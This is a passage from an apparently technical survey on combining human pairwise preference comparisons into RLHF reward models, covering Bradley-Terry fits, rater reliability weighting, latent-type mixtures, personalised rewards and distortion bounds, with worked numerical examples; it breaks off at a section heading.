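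In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear rewards, which multiply each feature of an answer by a weight and add up the results. A reward model has this form if it keeps a language model's embedding fixed and trains only a final layer on top. They prove that a linear reward fitted with the logistic loss can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. The same holds for any other convex loss that never falls as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen answer's, except in degenerate cases where scoring every answer equally is already optimal.

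A constructed example with four answers and two features, accuracy and jokes, shows how this happens. All raters value each mark of accuracy at 1 point. Three quarters of them also value each joke at 4 points, and the other quarter value each joke at −4 points. Every rater compares every pair of answers and always picks the one worth more to them.

| Answer | Jokes | Accuracy | Value to 75% | Value to 25% | Fitted score |
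|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 1.17 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0.23 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.14 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.21 |

All the raters prefer Z to Y, because Z is more accurate and neither has any jokes. But the linear reward that minimises the BT loss is 0.233 × jokes − 0.070 × accuracy. It penalises accuracy, even though all the raters want it, and so ranks Y above Z.

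This happens because comparisons do not record how much better one answer is. W and X each beat Y by 75% to 25%, although W has five more jokes than Y and X has only one more. A weight on jokes large enough to explain X's win would predict too large a win for W. X is also less accurate than Y, so the fit compensates by giving inaccuracy a positive weight. This improves the predictions for the disputed pairs by more than it worsens the prediction for the single pair Y and Z.

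A linear reward with the majority's own weights, 4 on jokes and 1 on accuracy, would rank Z above Y and agree with the majority on every pair. If raters compared Y with Z twice as often as each other pair, the fitted weight on accuracy would become positive and the error would disappear.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how disagreement limits the fit. If raters agreed about everything, the fit could keep widening the gaps between scores to rank each pair correctly. When they disagree, a large gap between two disputed answers increases the loss whichever answer scores higher, so the weights have to stay small. Pairs that are common or differ greatly in their features then have the most influence on the fit, which can override a unanimous preference about a small or unusual difference.

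Majority labels only partly solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted to them reproduces the majority ranking whenever some linear reward can. However, no linear method that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair can guarantee unanimity, because a unanimous vote and a 51-to-49 vote give such a method the same input.

They propose a different rule that meets both requirements. It first rules out any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Among the remaining rankings that a linear reward can produce, it gives first place to the answer with the most majority wins, second place to the answer with the most wins among those that can still come second, and so on. It also satisfies a form of monotonicity, meaning that if a rater moves the winner up their ranking, it stays in first place. A computer can apply it quickly to a fixed list of answers, but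 the rule requires the majority preference on every pair, and most pairs in ordinary RLHF data have no votes.

### Richer reward functions and trained models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that these errors persist with more flexible reward functions. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer whose fixed width is at least two units, given suitable limits on the size of their parameters. Three raters and two features are enough to produce the errors in both cases.

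Their proofs start with two answers at the same point and arrange the others so that a function in the chosen family gives every answer its ideal score. Near the shared point, that function decreases in a direction that every rater prefers. Moving one of the two answers slightly in that direction barely changes the best fit, so the best fit ranks the improved answer below the other.

The construction uses more answers when the function is more flexible. It uses 8 answers for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. For a network 100 units wide, the formula gives about 1.5 million. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers.

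The proofs show that training on the usual loss does not guarantee unanimity, but they do not show that trained reward models often violate it. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and neither they nor Hollender and Kraiczy test a trained reward model. The failures depend on carefully arranged answers, and in the proofs the two misranked answers are almost identical, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Developers also often train the embedding along with the final layer, as Halpern and colleagues note, which gives the model far more freedom than a fixed set of features.

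That freedom helps most with answers that resemble the training data. For a new answer, the model has to rely on what it learned about features in general. If accurate answers in the data also tended to lack something the majority liked, the model could presumably learn the wrong lesson about accuracy, as in the example with jokes. If agreement were not perfect and 1% of raters preferred Y to Z, the pull towards the right order would be even weaker.

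Complete agreement is rare among thousands of raters, but Hollender and Kraiczy also have in mind developers who judge answers against a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each principle can be treated as a voter. Two or three principles will often agree, and a reward model that then prefers the less helpful and more harmful answer is clearly wrong.

For linear rewards, they prove that the fit again respects unanimous preferences if at least two voters differ and the feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The fit can still contradict a majority, and if the lengths are unequal, it can contradict even a unanimous preference. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

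## Models that give each rater or group its own parameters

Every fit described so far treats a comparison the same way regardless of who made it. If the data identify the rater behind each comparison, a model can give some raters more weight than others, sort raters into groups with separate scores, or estimate a reward function for each person.

### Weighting raters by reliability

The heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model gives each rater u a number γ_u that multiplies the difference in scores:

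P(u: i ≻ j) = σ(γ_u(s_i − s_j)).

All raters share the scores s. When option i's score is 1 higher than the other option's, a rater with γ = 1 picks i 73% of the time, a rater with γ = 3 picks it 95% of the time, and a rater with γ = 0 picks it 50% of the time. Doubling every score and halving every γ changes no prediction, so analysts fix the scale, for instance by setting the average γ to 1.

The fit alternates between two steps. With the γ values held fixed, each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by

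γ_u × (1 − σ(γ_u(s_winner − s_loser))).

A rater with a larger γ_u therefore moves the scores more, at least when the options are close. With the scores held fixed, γ_u rises when the rater picks the higher-scoring option and falls when they pick the other one. Raters therefore gain influence by agreeing with current scores that depend most on the raters who already have influence.

An older model, CrowdBT, dates from 2013. It supposes that a rater reports their judgement with probability β_u and reports the opposite otherwise:

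P(u: i ≻ j) = β_u σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − β_u) σ(s_j − s_i).

A rater with β = 1/2 chooses between the two items at random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that CrowdBT needs questions with known answers to set its starting values for β.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a model called BBQ, in which a rater makes a real judgement with probability q_u and tosses a coin otherwise:

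P(u: i ≻ j) = q_u σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q_u)/2.

Substituting q = 2β − 1 shows that this is CrowdBT with β confined to the range from 1/2 to 1. Aczel and colleagues fit it with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating how likely each comparison is to have been a judgement rather than a coin toss and refitting the model. If the recorded result has probability p under the current scores, the chance that it was a judgement is q_u p / (q_u p + (1 − q_u)/2), and the comparison counts as that fraction of a vote. For a rater with q = 0.5, choosing an option whose score leads by 1 counts as 0.59 of a vote, and choosing its opponent counts as 0.35. The rater's new q is roughly the average of these fractions over all their comparisons.

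### Eighty raters against twenty

Suppose 80 raters have BT scores of 1, 0 and −1 for options A, B and C, and 20 raters have the reverse. Both camps are equally consistent, and everyone compares every pair many times. If the 80 have γ = 1, the fits are:

| Model | γ for the 20 | Scores for A, B, C | Prediction for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BT | 1 | 0.52, 0, −0.52 | 74% |
| γ may not be negative | 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 88% |
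| γ may be negative | −1 | 1, 0, −1 | 88% |

Shejole and colleagues allow γ to be negative and describe a rater at −1 as adversarial. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) also divides raters into faithful and adversarial populations. A negative γ reverses the push in the formula above, so each time one of the 20 picks C over A, the fit raises A and lowers C.

If γ can't be negative, the best-fitting value for the 20 is zero, so the scores are the same as if the 20 had never taken part. A 51–49 split would also give these scores, whereas ordinary BT scores would be almost tied.

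Reversing the sign of every score and every γ leaves all the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore can't tell from the comparisons alone which camp is reporting in reverse, and has to add an assumption, such as that most raters are honest.

Reliability weights can also change which option comes first. In the 55–45 population from earlier, where 55% rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 45% rank B ≻ C ≻ A, suppose every rater compares all three pairs. The best fit of BBQ's formula, without its priors, gives q = 1 to the 55% and q = 0 to the 45%. This fit ranks A first, while the ordinary BT model ranks B first. Raters in the 45% disagree with the order A, B, C on two of the three pairs, which is a worse match than coin tosses would give on average, so the fit treats their answers as noise.

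### Tests where there is a right answer

Reliability weights make sense when raters are all trying to measure the same thing. In the main test by Shejole and colleagues, 4,091 online workers judged which of two people in photographs was older. The researchers knew the people's real ages, so a worker who disagreed with the majority could be wrong. Their weighted fit put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for ordinary BT. The gain may be so small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters, the weighted fits held up much better than ordinary BT.

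In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a two-stage method. The first stage fits the heterogeneous model, with every γ above zero, to get a consensus ranking. The second takes scores from a separate predictive model and changes them as little as possible to match that ranking. On a task in which 624 workers compared the reading difficulty of texts, ordinary BT's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.340 with the true reading levels (1 would be a perfect match), and the heterogeneous model's reached up to 0.375. The second stage raised these correlations to 0.373 and up to 0.410, though the predictive model alone scored 0.399.

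Xie and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, weighting gives more precise scores than ordinary BT whenever raters differ in reliability. Their proof assumes that every comparison comes from one shared list of true scores, so it doesn't cover raters who want different things. Their examples are tasks such as judging how hard a courier's route is, and they explicitly exclude tasks meant to satisfy individual preferences.

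The tests of BBQ come closer to matters of taste. In one of them, raters chose between images that 28 compression systems had produced. Some raters had passed checks of their eyesight and screens. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method put the same system first as the official leaderboard of a compression contest did:

| Raters | BT without rater quality | CrowdBT | BBQ |
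|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Both together | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

BBQ helped a lot in finding the top option when raters were unscreened. The three methods barely differed in how well they agreed with the whole leaderboard. Across all eight datasets, BBQ was best or tied for best at finding the top option.

However, the leaderboard also comes from pooled human comparisons, so matching it doesn't show that BBQ handled dissenting raters properly. The unscreened raters' estimated quality correlated at 0.72 with how often they agreed with the final ranking. Aczel and colleagues present this as a sign that BBQ finds unreliable raters, but a competent rater with unusual taste would also get a low score. Two of the three authors worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells rater-quality evaluation and paid for the image study.

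### Limiting the weights

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, start from the assumption that most differences between raters are legitimate. Eight clinicians marked possible answers to 57 deliberately ambiguous questions in psychiatry, such as how urgently to treat a patient or how to record a visit. Some clinicians were stricter than others, and the researchers thought this reflected real differences in expertise. They turned the marks into comparisons and fitted

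P(u: i ≻ j) = σ(c_u + γ_u(s_i − s_j)),

where c_u is an offset for each clinician. They kept γ between 0.5 and 2, so the fit could neither ignore a clinician nor reverse their votes. If the offsets are zero, one clinician's comparison of two nearly equal answers has at most four times the pull of another's.

This fit always ranked the answer that the question's writer thought best among the top three of five, while ordinary BT sometimes ranked it last. The test rewards agreement with a single clinician, and Lamparth and colleagues concede that it is not ideal. They also report that removing the limits made little difference to their results, so for this small group of experts the limits were mostly a precaution.

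### Telling carelessness from dissent

A low γ shows that a rater disagrees with the consensus, but not why. Other evidence can help distinguish careless raters from those with a minority taste. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2016) describes workers, and robots posing as workers, who click the same side every time to get paid quickly. A person with a minority taste would choose their preferred option on whichever side it appeared. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) estimates how each worker reacts to irrelevant features, such as position on the screen, to reduce their effect on the scores. Questions with undisputed answers, such as which of two photographed people is older when the age gap is large, also catch careless raters without penalising taste.

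The test mentioned earlier, asking the same person twice, is more informative still. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code a choice of one option as +1 and a choice of the other as −1. Each rater has an average answer, and the variance of these averages across raters, τ, measures lasting disagreement. They prove that

(chance that two raters disagree) − (chance that one rater contradicts themselves) = τ/2.

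In the 80/20 example, two randomly chosen raters disagree about A and C 40% of the time, but one rater asked twice gives different answers only 21% of the time. Much of the split is therefore lasting disagreement between raters.

The formula assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on their memory of the first. It makes sense to swap the two options when repeating a question, because otherwise a rater who always clicks left would appear to have firm opinions. A rater who has no preference but must choose will contradict themselves as often as a careless one. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain reveals how often they have no preference. Because τ describes the group's disagreement on one question, judging a particular rater requires repeating many questions to that rater.

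### Separate scores for hidden groups

Instead of giving all raters the same scores with different weights, a mixture model supposes that each rater belongs to one of K latent types, unrecorded groups with their own scores. If type k makes up a share π_k of the raters and gives option i the score s_ik, then a randomly drawn rater prefers i to j with probability

P(i ≻ j) = Σ_k π_k σ(s_ik − s_jk).

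EM can fit this model too, with each rater's type now the unobserved variable. The first step estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each type k, which is proportional to π_k times the product of the probabilities that type k's scores give to that rater's choices. The second step sets each π_k to the average of type k's probabilities across raters and refits each type's scores, weighting each rater's comparisons by the probability that the rater belongs to that type. The two steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

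For example, suppose there are two equally common types of rater, one preferring A to B 88% of the time and the other preferring B to A 88% of the time. A rater who picks A in a single comparison has an 88% chance of belonging to the first type. After three comparisons, the chance is 99.8% if they picked A every time, but 88% if they picked A twice and B once.

In the 80/20 example, a mixture with the right number of types would give each group its own scores and estimate the group sizes as 80% and 20%. The minority's choices would not count as errors or lower the majority's scores.

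### Why one comparison per person is not enough

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that latent types can't be recovered if each person makes only one comparison, however many people take part. The paper writes a person's reward as β·ψ, where ψ lists an answer's features and β lists the weights the person puts on them. If half the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every pair splits 50–50, as in the earlier example of two halves with reversed scores. This holds for any β, so it is impossible to tell from the data which β is correct, or whether everyone is indifferent.

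The same cancellation happens when the camps are unequal. In the 80/20 example, the 20 cancel 20 of the 80. Replacing those 40 people with 40 who have no preference and toss coins leaves the share on every pair unchanged. The two populations differ only when people choose among three options or answer the same question twice:

| | 80% favour A ≻ B ≻ C, 20% the reverse | 60% favour A ≻ B ≻ C, 40% indifferent |
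|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 64% | 64% |
| Prefer A to C | 73% | 73% |
| Choose A from all three | 55% | 53% |
| Choose B from all three | 24% | 28% |
| Choose C from all three | 21% | 19% |
| Contradict themselves on A and C | 21% | 33% |

For choices among three options, the table uses the usual extension of BT, in which a person picks option i with probability e^(s_i) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)). Both opposed camps rank B second, so they choose it less often than indifferent people do.

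Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem from econometrics. It shows that a single choice from three or more options per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of β, given unlimited people and the following conditions:

- Rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the formula above.
- The distribution of β has finite moments that don't grow too fast, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails.
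- The options' features vary freely in every direction around zero.
- The options that people see don't depend on their tastes.

The third condition is hard to meet for text, because real answers may never combine certain features. The fourth fails if a chatbot already adapts its answers to the user. The differences in the table are only 2 to 4 percentage points, so a researcher would need many people to detect them.

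Two answers per person can reveal the types under the stronger assumption that there are two camps with exactly opposite scores. Let m be the majority camp's average answer about A and C, coded +1 and −1 as before. Since raters contradict themselves 21% of the time, m² = 1 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.58, so m is about 0.76. The average answer over everyone is 0.46, which must equal m(2π − 1), so the majority's share π is 80%. Without the assumption that the camps are opposites, there are three unknowns (the share, and each camp's probability of choosing A) but only two measured numbers, so many combinations would fit.

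The problem disappears if each person makes many comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's β can be determined from their choice probabilities if the compared options differ in enough independent ways. The number of different comparisons each person must make grows with the number of features, which is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that the average reward across the population also can't be determined from anonymous comparisons.

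### Training a chatbot for each type

Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model without a separate reward model. They start with K copies of a language model, one for each type of rater. After each estimate of the raters' types, they train every copy on all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its rater belongs to that copy's type. The method needs no demographic labels, but its memory use grows in proportion to K.

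In one test, three artificial personalities chose the phrases that suited them best. Personalities 1 and 2 had exactly opposite tastes and each made up 30% of users, and personality 3 made up the other 40%. Every user made just one choice. The researchers then measured how often the best copy for each personality favoured the phrase that the personality preferred:

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
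|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM, choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM, choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types and much more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With choices among three options, the two opposed personalities gained 5 and 7 points over the single model, and the largest group lost 3 points. This fits the theory, although a choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two. The method still performed far worse than training with known types.

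The second test used real polling data to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 questions. Compared with a single model, EM raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain, the smallest group at 15% of users, and by about 1 point for Pakistan. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 2 points for Indonesia and Mexico, so the average barely changed. For all four countries, though, the best copy favoured the preferred answers by a wider margin than the single model did. In both tests the researchers picked the best copy for each group themselves, whereas a deployed system would have to work out which copy suits a new user.

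### Minimising the largest regret

If the developer can't tell users apart, everyone has to get the same chatbot. For this case, Chidambaram and colleagues define type k's regret under a chatbot π as

R_k(π) = (type k's average reward from its own best chatbot) − (type k's average reward from π).

They look for the chatbot that minimizes the largest regret of any type, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their practical version trains a model for a while, measures each type's regret, gives more weight to comparisons from the types with the most regret, and trains again.

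This rule doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. Suppose one type prefers A to B by 1 unit and another prefers B to A by 3 units. If the chatbot gives answer A with probability p, the regrets are 1 − p and 3p. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/4. The chatbot therefore gives A a quarter of the time whether the first type makes up 60% of people or 95%, even though at 95% always giving A would produce the highest average utility.

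The rule is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the second type's preference were 6 units instead of 3, p would fall to 1/7. As with the ordinary BT score, a fitted gap in rewards can be large merely because people answer consistently, so consistent types may get too much weight. The rule prevents any sizeable minority from being outvoted completely, but it also lets a very small type with extreme fitted scores, perhaps an artifact of the algorithm, largely determine the result.

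In the country test, the largest regret was 1.73 with this rule, against 3.18 for a single ordinary model and 3.54 for an even mixture of the copies. In the personality test, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The researchers calculated these regrets from the rewards implied by the trained copies, so errors in identifying the types also affect the regrets. They chose four types by tuning in both tests, even though the second had only three personalities. They also acknowledge that real tastes probably vary continuously and that EM's result depends on its starting point.

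### Personal rewards from shared components

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, allow for continuous variation by giving each person their own mix of shared components:

r_u(x) = θ_u1 ψ_1(x) + θ_u2 ψ_2(x) + … + θ_uk ψ_k(x).

The system uses everyone's comparisons to learn the functions ψ_1 to ψ_k, which score an answer x on k qualities. Each person u has their own weights θ_u. The qualities could be accuracy and humour, for example, but they need not correspond to anything with a name. For a new person, the system keeps the functions fixed and estimates only that person's k weights.

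This saves a great deal of data. An embedding may describe an answer with thousands of numbers, and estimating a separate weight on each would take far more comparisons than most people would make. In the error bound that Park and colleagues derive, the error from the shared components shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, while the error from personal weights depends on roughly k divided by the number of comparisons per person. Doubling the number of components therefore requires up to twice as many comparisons from each person for the same guarantee. These theoretical rates don't translate directly into a number of questions to ask a real user.

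The comparisons also have to cover all the components. In the earlier example, answers W and X had different numbers of jokes but were equally accurate, so someone who compared only those two would reveal whether they like jokes but not how much they value accuracy. With suitable comparisons, personal weights would remove the error in that example, where a single linear reward ranked Y above Z although everyone preferred Z. Raters who disagree about jokes would have different weights on jokes, and their disagreement would no longer distort the weight on accuracy.

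With only one component, the formula becomes r_u(x) = θ_u ψ(x), which is the heterogeneous BT model with θ_u in place of γ_u. A negative weight is reasonable in this model. In the 80/20 example, it correctly predicts the minority's choices and would let a platform show those 20 people the options they like. The harm comes from publishing the shared scores as everyone's ranking and treating negative weights as evidence of bad faith.

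Personal rewards can still favour common tastes, because the shared components are fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons. Suppose most people differ only in how much they like jokes, and a few care mainly about religious language. If the model has only one component, that component will probably track jokes, and no weight on it can express the few's preference about religious language. The guarantees from Park and colleagues assume that the shared components can represent every person's true reward and that people's weights vary along all of them.

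When people supply too little data for personal weights, Park and colleagues propose grouping them and learning one reward function per group. Each function then has more training data but fits each person in the group less closely. Someone whose tastes match no group gets the nearest group's reward function.

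## What comparisons reveal about strength of preference

Estimating separate scores for groups or individuals requires several comparisons from each rater, but much preference data consists of single, unlabelled comparisons. In general, these cannot show which option has the higher average utility, because each comparison counts once, however strong the rater's preference.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B by 0.5 units of utility, 20% prefer B to A by 4.58 units, and everyone answers according to the BT formula. Members of the larger group pick A 62% of the time and members of the smaller group pick it 1% of the time, so A's overall share is

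0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.50.

The BT model gives A and B equal scores, as it would if every rater were indifferent between them, even though B's average utility is higher by 0.2 × 4.58 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52.

This happens because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Going from indifference to a preference of 0.5 units raises a rater's chance of picking their favourite by 12 percentage points. Doubling the minority's preference for B from 4.58 to 9.16 units raises their chance of picking B by only 1 point, since they already pick it 99% of the time. The doubling would nearly triple B's lead in average utility but lower A's share by 0.2 points.

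Counting votes would rank options by total utility if choice probabilities rose linearly with utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes an older result in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility to them, so the expected number of votes equals the option's total utility.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which the harm from choosing the option that wins more comparisons has no limit. If 70% of users prefer one option by 1 unit and 30% prefer the other by M units, the first option wins more than 51% of comparisons however large M is.

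They also work out how much each rater counts when a developer fits a linear reward with the usual loss and the feature differences between answers follow a bell curve. The fitted reward is a weighted average of the raters' reward functions. A rater's weight is p(1 − p), averaged over the pairs, where p is the rater's chance of picking the first answer. The weight is 0.25 for a rater who splits 50–50, 0.09 for one who splits 90–10 and 0.01 for one who splits 99–1, so raters with firmer preferences get less weight. Aouad and colleagues write that the firmest raters end up with no influence at all. Under their own assumptions, though, firmer raters also have larger rewards, which offset the smaller weights, so a rater's total influence levels off at a fixed amount.

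### Why more data does not help

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes raters always pick the option they value more. In the earlier example, 60% prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 3, so B has the higher average utility. If the 40% preferred B by only 1 unit, A would have the higher average utility, but every recorded answer would be the same. Any method that always gives the same output for the same data therefore gets one of the two cases wrong.

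Noisy answers do not solve this if each person gives only one. A noisy rater's chance of picking A depends on how strongly they prefer it, but the data reveal only the average of those chances. In a mirror image of the 80/20 population, 80% prefer B by 0.5 and 20% prefer A by 4.58. Both populations split 50–50, but B has the higher average utility in the original and A has it in the mirror image. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the impossibility to every continuous link function, so replacing the logistic curve with another continuous curve does not help.

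### Comparing strength between people

The figures 0.5 and 4.58 are comparable only if a unit of preference means the same thing for everyone. But choices show the size of a preference only relative to the rater's own noise. Suppose the 20% are careful people whose preferences and noise are both a tenth as large as assumed. Their answers would be the same, so no number of choices could show which description is right. Yet they would prefer B by only 0.458 units, and average utility would favour A by 0.31.

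Some economists deny that comparing the strength of different people's preferences has any factual meaning. Without such comparisons, collective choice is very restricted. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings meets a short list of basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, which traced this result to the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people. Allowing some comparison makes it possible to rank options by average utility.

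Another argument for the average is technical. Comparisons determine each person's scores only up to an added constant, so adding 10 to all of one person's scores shouldn't change the winner. It can change the winner under a rule that picks the option whose lowest score from any person is highest, but not under averaging, because every option's average rises by the same amount. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves, under mild conditions, that a rule combining only the scores people give to an option must be a weighted average if added constants are never to change the winner. The regret rule described earlier avoids the problem by subtracting each type's score for its own best chatbot. The argument still assumes that everyone's scores use the same units. The paper also calls the choice of weights a social and policy question, and notes that in some cases people may not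 have a reward function at all.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule achieves with unlimited comparisons. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η is the same for everyone and sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At η = 4.6, a rater picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time.

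They prove that if each person makes one anonymous comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many options. For large η, this is close to η/2. In the proof, a small minority values one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at a tiny amount ε. If the minority's share is q, every pair splits 50–50 when

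q(σ(η) − 1/2) = (1 − q)ηε/4,

where the right-hand side uses the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which is 1/4. The special option's average utility is q and that of each other option is (1 − q)ε, and the ratio of the two is D. Since every pair is tied, no rule can find the special option except by luck.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the BT model without a drift penalty is at most D², which grows in proportion to η², and at least about η when η is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the upper limit to 2D when each option faces every other equally often. For large η, 2D is just over η. In the table, the first limit applies to any rule and the other two apply to BT.

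| η | Best picked over worst | No rule can guarantee less than | BT loses at most (2025 proof) | BT loses at most (2026 proof) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

All the limits become more severe as raters become more consistent, because strength of preference is inferred from the noise in their choices. If a rater always picks their favourite, the comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer it.

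Collecting several answers per person does not automatically lower the limit. Gölz and colleagues show that D remains a lower limit for any rule that seldom picks an option that loses to every other option by majority vote. Borda's rule and most other respected voting rules have this property. In a slightly altered version of the population above, the special option loses every majority vote, so these rules seldom pick it.

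A large ratio can correspond to a small loss. With a minority of 1% and η = 4.6, the special option's average utility is 0.010 and the others' is 0.004. The ratio is 2.34, but the difference is only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where the utility scale's zero is set, which comparisons can't determine.

These populations are artificial, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also looks at real opinions. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the share of each group that gave each answer. Borda's rule ranked the third answer first, although it was each group's second or third choice. Ranking by average reward put "not at all likely"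 first. The researchers picked this question as an illustration. Across 1,519 Pew questions, changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 and the top option in 136.

### Training close to a reference model

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, also called the reference model, can make the loss much worse. They compare the trained chatbot with the best one that stays equally close to the reference model. Here is a version of their example with η = 4.6:

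| Answer | Value to 96% | Value to 4% | Average utility | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose c makes up 99% of the answers that raters see, so a and b nearly always face c. The BT model then scores b above a, because b wins slightly more often. This would not matter if the chatbot could give any answer, since c has both the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model gives a and b half the time each and almost never gives c. Training can make the chatbot stop giving a or b, but can't change it enough to give c often. It therefore learns to give b, although a has five times the average utility. In a similar population with a minority of 2 in 10,000, at η = 10, average utility falls by a factor of about 500.

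Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with η. The loss has no limit if the options in a pair are not drawn independently, for instance because a developer chooses which options to pair. They leave open how large the loss from RLHF can be when the reference model generates the answers that raters compare. The risk is presumably greatest when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's answers.

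The maximal lottery, a rule described later, achieves the limit D even when training must stay close to the reference model. But this guarantee covers only the population's average, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups of users. The paper examines whether a chatbot that knows something about its users could meet the guarantee for several overlapping groups at once.

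### Following majorities when tastes are symmetric

Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are symmetric, which lets them rank options by average utility using anonymous comparisons. Symmetry means that for every rater whose preference for A over B is stronger than the average by some amount, there is another whose preference is weaker than the average by the same amount. Bell-shaped distributions of tastes, a standard assumption in economics, meet this condition.

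Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. If A and B have equal averages, symmetry splits the votes 50–50. Raising everyone's value for A by the same amount then gives A a majority. The researchers' sign estimator therefore fits the reward function that agrees with the most comparisons, regardless of the size of the score gaps. In the 55–45 population from earlier, it ranks A first, whereas the ordinary BT fit ranks B first.

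The assumption fails when a small group cares much more than everyone else, so the poorer students in the Pell Grant example would still lose under the sign estimator. Suppose 85% of raters prefer A by 0.5 and 15% prefer B by 4.58. A wins 53% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, even though average utility favours B by 0.26.

Finding the best agreement exactly can be very hard for a computer, so the researchers use a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. Their error bound shrinks with the inverse cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons.

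They tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a linear reward to each person's estimates and treated the average of these rewards as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the fitted reward's feature weights and the true ones was 63° for the usual method and 41° for the sign estimator. The usual method's reward disagreed with the true average on about 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator's on just under 8%. The sign estimator also beat EM, which used the raters' identities to sort them into two, three or five types.

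The researchers did not make these tastes symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. But the simulated people differed by only 10 percentage points on average in their chance of preferring an answer, so the test provides little evidence about a minority with much stronger preferences than everyone else.

### Asking the same question again

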